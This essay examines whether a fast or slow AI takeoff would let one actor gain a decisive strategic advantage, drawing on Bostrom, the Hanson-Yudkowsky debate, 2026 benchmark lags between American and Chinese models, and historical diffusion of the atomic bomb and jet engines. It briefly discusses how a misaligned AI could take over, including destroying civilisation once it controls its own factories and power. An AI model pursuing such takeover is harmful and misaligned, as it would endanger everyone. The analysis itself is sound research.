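# Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage: would one actor pull ahead, or would AI power stay divided?

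## What do "decisive strategic advantage" and "multipolar" mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level ability at research to ability far beyond it. Decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Researchers discuss the two together because the first company or state whose AI systems speed up AI research might gain a lead that no rival could undo. Rivals might also catch up within months by copying the leader, stealing from it or finishing their own work. The debate over which outcome is more likely dates back to at least 2008. In much of it, the two sides have addressed different questions, one discussing how fast AI improves and the other how long secrets can be kept.

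### Speed, leads and gaps

Takeoff speed is the pace of that passage in calendar time. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord put a fast takeoff at months, weeks or days and a slow one at years or decades. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prefers an economic test, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Growth would then pass through roughly 19% a year on its way to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, objected in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that output may give no such warning, because he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ends. The economic test's terms are also confusing, since a takeoff that Christiano counts as slow can still finish in a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about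 the forecaster Tom Davidson's work, gives this as one of his reasons for disliking the terms. Calendar time is more useful for questions about leads, because people count leads in months too.

A software intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a fast takeoff. In such an explosion, recursive self-improvement would accelerate AI progress through better algorithms and training methods, without additional chips. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace human intelligence as its main driver, and each generation then builds a stronger successor. Nobody knows how far this loop would run before reaching diminishing returns.

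Two more terms describe the distance between competitors. The time lead is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. If a follower trails by six months and the useful output of AI systems doubles every year, the leader's systems do about 1.4 times as much as the follower's. If output doubles every month, they do 64 times as much. The ratio is 2^(L/D), where L is the time lead and D is the doubling time. This formula assumes that both parties progress at the same rate, which may well be false. A follower who copies the leader will progress faster, and one who lacks chips will progress more slowly.

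### Bostrom's definition and its neighbours

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The "other advantages" could include money, allies and surprise. Because the advantages need only be "sufficient" for domination, an actor can have a DSA without using it.

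The actor might use that ability to build a singleton, an older idea of Bostrom's. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. It may contain great internal variety, as a liberal state does.

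An outcome is unipolar when one actor holds power that no rival or coalition can check, and multipolar when several actors keep enough power to check one another. Actors in a multipolar world may still be unequal, and they may fight. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could reorder the power of states, uses a stricter definition, reserving "multipolar" for a world in which no nation has a decisive strategic advantage through at least the end of the twenty-first century.

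People often credit an actor with a DSA when it has merely come first. The United States built the atomic bomb first, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the Soviet Union needed four more years even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether the United States could have used those years to take over the world. One thought the first few bombs would have been enough if more had followed quickly. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that American bombers might not have reached their targets. Grace added that even if the country could have taken over the world, any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so.

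Having the best model does not by itself give an actor a DSA either. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together do more valuable work than the rest of humanity. If different parties control those copies, nobody has a DSA, because the program is not a single strategic unit. A developer that sells access to everyone, including rival governments, is in roughly this position.

Military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, but it can be local or brief. Kokotajlo borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten, and guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland. He guesses that two years later the Axis powers stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which then united and defeated them. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to argue that being much more powerful than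 an opponent does not guarantee the ability to subdue it. Those wars are imperfect evidence, since the United States limited what it was willing to spend and whom it was willing to kill in all of them. But Mateusz includes such limits in his standard, because he thinks advocates of an AI race have in mind an advantage that would let a country impose its values in a morally acceptable way, a condition that Bostrom's definition does not include.

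How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends partly on what its holder wants. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala points out that an AI system indifferent to human life could use cruder means of takeover than one that valued the people now living, and so would need less ability.

Finally, holding a DSA is different from ruling. Grace's summary separates the question of whether a project will attain a DSA from the question of whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton. A singleton could also form without a DSA, as it would if states that had never held one agreed to a world government.

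### Two hard cases

An actor that could dominate the world but chooses not to still has a DSA, but it is harder to say whether that world is unipolar. Kokotajlo thinks this choice is a real possibility for a human project that succeeds in aligning its AI. He suggests that the project might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which a state reaches superintelligence first, holds a DSA and then uses it to give all humans a roughly equal say over the future. The essay classes this story as multipolar, although its definition of multipolar outcomes requires that no nation have a DSA.

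The inconsistency goes away if one asks whether the actor can reverse its restraint. If the actor only refrains from using its advantage, everyone else still depends on its goodwill, and the world stays unipolar for as long as the advantage lasts. If it gives up the ability or lets rivals catch up, the world becomes multipolar. Kokotajlo's example fits neither case cleanly. A project that polices a ban on its competitors has declined to govern, but it is already exercising the first of the powers by which Bostrom defines a singleton, unless the United Nations really controls the enforcement.

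Mateusz describes the nuclear stand-off as one in which each side can destroy the other but neither can control it, and concludes that neither has a DSA. That is right by Bostrom's wording, because being able to destroy a rival is not the same as being able to dominate it. Such a world is dangerous but still multipolar. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, holds the stand-off in place.

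Sotala adds that any destructive plan requires the ability to rebuild afterwards, even if the attacker need not fear retaliation. An AI system that wiped out civilization while it still depended on power stations run by people would gain little. But if it could run its own factories and power supply, destroying everyone else could be a way of taking control.

### How the dispute developed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its tools to itself and uses them to build better tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools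 that would help it build better ones, and showed the public its first mouse in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nothing. Hanson explained this by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that leaks and shared standards narrow a winner's margin. Yudkowsky emphasized recursion, the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and argued that this was why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Bostrom's book then presented the best-known version of the single-project view, in which a project that starts its takeoff slightly ahead may reach superintelligence while the runner-up, already in its own takeoff, is still far inferior. Hanson was unpersuaded and replied with a post called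 "I Still Don't Get Foom".

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He said that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made the fuller case, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Many readers concluded that a gradual takeoff would leave power divided. Sotala rejected the assumption behind this, arguing that a hard takeoff (an older term for a fast one) would be enough for a DSA but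 is not necessary, since a modest edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might do. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single project would be able to gain a DSA. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew one of his key arguments as seriously flawed and offered a repaired version. His estimate is therefore shaky, but a gradual takeoff and one dominant actor are still compatible, however likely or unlikely the combination is.

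### The chain behind a unipolar outcome

For one actor to win through a lead in AI, five things have to happen.

1. A lead exists when takeoff begins.
2. The lead becomes a large capability gap.
3. The gap lasts long enough to be useful.
4. The leader converts the gap into power.
5. The leader uses that power, and the result becomes irreversible.

The following sections test each link. The first two depend on the time leads and takeoff speeds already defined. Sotala's example qualifies this, since the gap needs to be large only in whichever field decides the contest.

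The third link is a race against diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first owner to others by imitation, purchase, publication, hiring or theft. AI capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model and so acquires some of its abilities. A developer may also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A shortage of compute can slow diffusion, because a follower who knows how to build the leader's model may still lack the compute to do it. Compute means both the hardware for training, running and experimenting with AI and the amount of calculation that hardware performs.

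How long a lead must last depends on the fourth link, turning a capability gap into lasting power. The conversion window is the calendar time the leader has to do this before followers catch up. If new weapons take three years to build and rivals need one year to catch up, even a very large gap closes before the leader can use it. The power can also be economic. The research organisation RAND uses the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for competition in which economic feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance. On the fifth link, Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up. He also expects that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and similar tools let it suppress every internal challenge.

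A chain like this is easy to overrate when each link looks strong. If each of the five links had a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33% of the time; at 0.95, they would all hold about 77% of the time. The probabilities need to be conditional because the links share causes. A very fast takeoff, for example, would widen the gap and also leave rivals less time to copy, so estimating each link in isolation and multiplying would give too low a number. The product also covers only one leader's attempt. If the first leader fails, a later one may succeed, and a singleton founded by treaty would not need the chain.

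## How large are the leads between AI developers today?

The first step toward a decisive strategic advantage is a lead that exists before takeoff begins. In data that the research organisation Epoch AI collected up to September 1, 2026, the best models of the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were less than a month apart. The best Chinese and open-weight models trailed them by about four to seven months on most measures. Some commentators that summer put the Chinese lag at a few weeks, and a press report later in the year put it at up to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and comparing different models and dates.

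### Turning scores into months

The most direct way to measure a lead is to count back from the release of a follower's newest model to the date a leader first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub author yaroslavvb (2026), counts back to the first proprietary model with at least the same score on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level.

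Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. The 3.4 months found by date matching are how much earlier a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score. The time lead is how long Z.ai will need to get from 51 to 60, which nobody can read off a chart in advance. The two numbers are equal only if Z.ai keeps advancing at the leader's past pace.

A combined index allows a second method, which starts from the difference in scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) on a single scale, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap in points therefore converts to months as

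months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14,

and a 5-point gap is worth about 4.3 months. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, scores 157.33, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48. The difference of 5.15 points comes to 4.4 months. Date matching on the same data also gives 4.4 months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score on March 5. That agreement is partly luck, since the top score moves in jumps, and the 90% uncertainty ranges of K3 and Fable 5 slightly overlap.

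Percentage gaps on a leaderboard are harder to convert into time. Suppose the best models halve their error rate on some test every six months. A leader at 80% and a follower at 60% are then six months apart. When the leader later reaches 98% and the follower 96%, they are still six months apart, although the gap has shrunk from twenty percentage points to two. Once both score 100%, the test cannot detect any lead.

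On a test that models are only starting to master, a large percentage-point gap may reflect a short lead in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that average pace, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

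The furniture test is also a task-specific measure, which covers one skill instead of averaging over many. Such a test can be more informative than an index if that skill would decide a contest. But a developer can be months ahead in one skill and level with its rivals in another, so the result can't be generalized to overall AI capability.

### Leading American developers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the top place between then and June 2026. Those 17 models held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

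The seven-week figure counts changes of model, and companies often replaced their own, so the lead passed between companies less often. In Epoch AI's September data, the top place went from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held it for three unbroken stretches of six to seven months each, while Google held it twice, for two to three weeks each time.

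A developer can hold first place for half a year with a lead of less than half a year. When OpenAI retook first place from Google in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro was two points, or less than two months, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI then stayed first by releasing a slightly better model every month or two.

The top models' scores are too close to rank them reliably. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the data behind Epoch AI's count of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. In the September data, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds new models and benchmarks, and the refits moved both scores by more than the gap between them. The count also treats any increase, however small, as a change at the top, so some leads would last longer if a new model had to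 win by a clear margin.

Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than to other American developers. On September 1 the best models from Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta scored between five and a half and seven and a half points below Fable 5, a lag of roughly four and a half to six months at 14 points a year. Google's entry was one of its smaller Flash models, so the company may have been closer than its score implies. China's Kimi K3 scored about the same as Google's model and slightly higher than those of xAI and Meta, so on this index, at least, only Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of China.

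### Closed and open-weight models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of them.

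That rule favors the follower. When the analysts required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores supports the longer figure, since it was 8 points (90% range 7 to 11), or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore better read as a lower estimate, and six or seven as the central one.

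An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months and about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers five months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at hacking ability alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models that American companies had released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack across about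 20 machines. AISI estimates this attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of a model from December 2025 and its cyber capabilities similar to those of a model from February 2026. Estimates of how far this model lags therefore differ by a factor of two.

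| Measure applied to GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model used for the match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 |
| Cyber capabilities (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 |
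| ECI, central estimates (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |

Every entry describes the same model on its release date, so the estimates differ because of the tests and the matching rules. The table also doesn't show how far the leading models had advanced by then. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks, even though it matched one that was only four months old. This is partly because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, which it observed in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came before those jumps, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

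A later result fits that warning but does not confirm it. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber-only version of its index. AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months, but the two organizations use different tests, so the difference does not establish that the gap grew.

### American and Chinese models

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing American and Chinese models largely repeats the comparison between closed and open ones. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the top of the ECI since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months when it was released, close to the short end of that range.

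Many people nevertheless took K3 as proof that the gap had closed. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it ranked ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In Arena's broader text ranking, it tied with Sol. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

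These judgements rest on real results, but they depend on choices, including the kind of test. Arena voters pick the web page or answer they prefer, and two models may please them equally while differing widely on problems that few voters would pose. Hacking tests can reveal such differences. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. K3 advanced the open-weight frontier, since it did better than GLM-5.2, as The Decoder noted, but it still trailed the closed frontier by a wide margin.

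The choice of US model for the comparison matters as much. In the results that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A writer can therefore report either a clear Chinese win or a clear Chinese loss by choosing between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, and Fable 5, which was five weeks old.

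The estimated lag can be weeks or months depending on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only Fable 5 and Sol. Fable 5 had come out on June 9, so date matching gives K3 a lag of about five weeks. On the ECI, K3's lag on the same day was 4.4 months. The figures differ because the two indices combine different tests. Several American models had also come out within a few points of one another that spring, so a small difference in K3's score moves the matching date by months.

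Commentary written when a follower launches a model also tends to make it look closer to the leader than it usually is, because its lag is shortest on release day and then grows daily until it releases a better model. On September 1, K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on the ECI, but its lag by date matching had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9 with no change in its score. Epoch's averages over many days avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer them to launch-week reactions.

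Reports from late 2026 suggest that the gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, and the article gives no measurements to support it. The article also cites Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's figure covers only cyber capabilities.

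The article's strongest evidence is the current ranking on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In June, Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 9 points, so the gap seems to have doubled to 18. Part of that increase may come from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on some of the added benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Separating the change in the models from the change in the test would require scores for both sets of models on the same version of the index. Some measurements support a lag of six to seven months in the autumn of 2026, but only for particular skills.

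### Errors in the estimates

Developers can tune a model to the public benchmarks outsiders use to judge it. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse relative to closed ones on benchmarks with private questions than on public benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, an index built from public results would understate the gap between open and closed models.

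Distillation could have a similar effect. A distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of question but fail on problems that need long trial and error. The Decoder offers this as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at writing exploits, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking. GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern well, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

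AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A lag measured in months also leaves out cost. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For the older Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. A follower whose model is months behind might therefore get more work done for the same money on the tasks its model can do.

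The largest unknown is what developers have not released. Every estimate above uses release dates, but a developer can use a model for its own research as soon as the model works. If the leader keeps a finished model private for h₁ months and the follower keeps one private for h₂ months, then

true lead = measured lag + (h₁ − h₂).

If a leader waits three months to release a finished model and a follower waits two weeks, a measured lag of four months between their releases means the follower is actually six and a half months behind. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, makes this argument about Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6. K2.6 was within about two months of Claude Opus 4.6, judging by release dates and the Artificial Analysis index. But the commenter says that Anthropic was already using Mythos, a much stronger model, internally in February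 2026, and guesses that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter thinks this alone puts the true gap at about six months.

Outsiders can rarely check such dates. Epoch AI agrees that the measured gap understates how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, because the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Between Anthropic and OpenAI, the error could go either way, and a difference of a few weeks in how long each company holds back a model would be enough to reverse their measured order.

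## How quickly have powerful technologies spread from their first owner?

Rivals have usually learned of an important innovation within a year or two and copied it within a few years. Wide use across an economy or an army has often taken decades. The Soviet Union took just over four years to match the American atomic bomb, the nearest precedent for a decisive technology. Chinese or open-weight AI models trail the leading American ones by four to seven months, already a shorter lag than most of these intervals. People who disagree about how quickly technology spreads can both be right, because they are often timing different stages.

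### Learning and copying in industry

In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. The detailed workings of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year.

Knowing how a product works is easier than making it. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, collected data on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product legally took, on average, about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years, so patents gave only limited protection.

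These averages give a rough idea of how far behind an imitator finishes. If the innovator needs T months and the imitator starts s months after it, then

lag = s + 0.7T − T = s − 0.3T.

An imitator's starting date can matter more than its speed. If a project takes three years, an imitator that starts on the day the product goes on sale finishes about 25 months behind. One that learns of the project after 12 to 18 months, and starts at once, finishes only one to seven months behind. The estimate of one to seven months is optimistic, because learning that a project has begun does not teach the imitator how to complete it.

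Citations suggest slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay before one firm cites another's work is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only once the borrowing firm has produced something of its own, so it shows when the firm used the work, not when it first learned of it.

National borders now slow this process very little. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, finds that patent citations across borders took 12% longer than domestic ones in 1988 but about the same time by 2020. Countries still differ greatly in their ability to build on foreign ideas. The report also finds that the United States reuses 70% of new technical combinations from China within five years, while China reuses less than 5% of American ones. But these figures are averages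 over many fields, so they are a poor guide to a field in which a country concentrates its effort, as China has in AI.

### Tacit knowledge and the jet engine

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. No laboratory succeeded from published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

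Jet engines show how this barrier can grow. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell its Nene engine to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied it, and by late 1950 MiG-15 fighters with engines derived from the Nene were fighting over Korea. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, yet its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. China's C919 airliner, which began commercial flights in 2023, uses engines from a joint venture between America's General Electric and France's Safran.

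The hottest turbine blades in a modern aircraft engine work in gas above the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal with fine cooling channels inside. A rival who cuts one open can measure its shape and composition, but can't learn from it the sequence of temperatures and timings used to make it, or what engineers learned from failed castings about avoiding defects. The leading makers also rely on specialist suppliers and decades of flight records, and they can spend billions of dollars on an engine that earns nothing for years. Mansfield similarly found that the firms he studied were more reluctant to send a process abroad than a product, because illegal copying of a process was much harder for them to detect.

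Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than they were a century ago, even with cyber-espionage. Jet engines support their argument, since the lead over China has lasted for decades. But that lead isn't permanent. China has narrowed the gap, and later J-20s fly with Chinese engines.

### The American atomic monopoly

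The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, just over 49 months later. In 1941, spies had given Soviet leaders a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely copied that design.

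The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951, which fits his estimate. Even with the stolen plans, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, which was scarce there in 1945, and its first reactor for making bomb plutonium started only in June 1948. The Soviet crash programme took four years, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project, whereas Mansfield's imitators were faster than the innovators they copied.

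Britain had even better access to the know-how, since its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But it did not test a bomb until October 1952, after the United States had cut off cooperation and while the British economy was still recovering from the war. Shortages of material and money seem to have held followers back more than missing knowledge did.

The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

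The interval was shorter for thermonuclear weapons, which draw much of their energy from fusion. The United States tested its first full-scale device on November 1, 1952, though it was far too large to use as a weapon. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel but had about one twenty-fifth of the explosive power. It tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955, three years after the American test. Espionage explains little of this speed, because Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 and the Americans found the successful design only in 1951. By then the Soviet atomic bomb program had given the country reactors, laboratories and experienced weapons designers, which helped it catch up again.

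The monopoly gave the United States less power than its length might suggest, because the country had few bombs for most of that time. The American stockpile held about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe. This supports the reader in Katja Grace's discussion group who doubted that the United States could have taken over the world.

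Japan surrendered within days of the two bombings in August 1945, although historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The American nuclear monopoly won few visible concessions from the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. An airlift kept the city supplied during the blockade. The United States also moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and allowed the United States to keep a smaller army, but it is unclear whether Stalin would have invaded otherwise.

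The United States also had to be willing to use its advantage. Some American officials and public figures favoured a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea. A more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and threatened to use them, so this case does not prove that a nuclear monopoly is worthless.

The Soviet Union built a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, but it took far longer to match the American nuclear force. In 1960 the United States still had roughly 18,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's about 1,600, and the Soviet Union had only recently acquired missiles that could reach American cities.

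### Wide use in economies and armies

Economists have measured this slower spread across countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. A 2008 draft of the paper put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35. It also found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented.

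The method infers the date of adoption from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives in a country and more slowly later, so a steeper curve implies a more recent arrival. The estimates can be inaccurate when records are poor or begin late. The draft discarded about a third of its 1,278 combinations of country and technology as implausible or imprecise.

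Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. That average includes many poor countries, but a contest for dominance depends on the strongest followers. The last column therefore gives the tenth-percentile lag, which only the fastest tenth of countries beat.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Tenth percentile in years |
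|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 9 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 |

The negative figure for 4G would mean that it was adopted before it was invented, so the shortest lags are only approximate. Even so, the fastest adopters were often decades ahead of the average country.

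A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't mean that it is heavily used there. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Newer mobile networks seem to have closed that gap, but the data for them measure how many people are within range of a signal, not how many use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year. At that rate, half of the gap would remain after 17 years. Gaps shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

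ChatGPT seems to break the pattern. WIPO notes that it had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, but they were using a service that ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI kept the model and could cut them off. So one company can keep control of a technology even as it reaches users everywhere, which no owner of a telegraph patent could have done for long.

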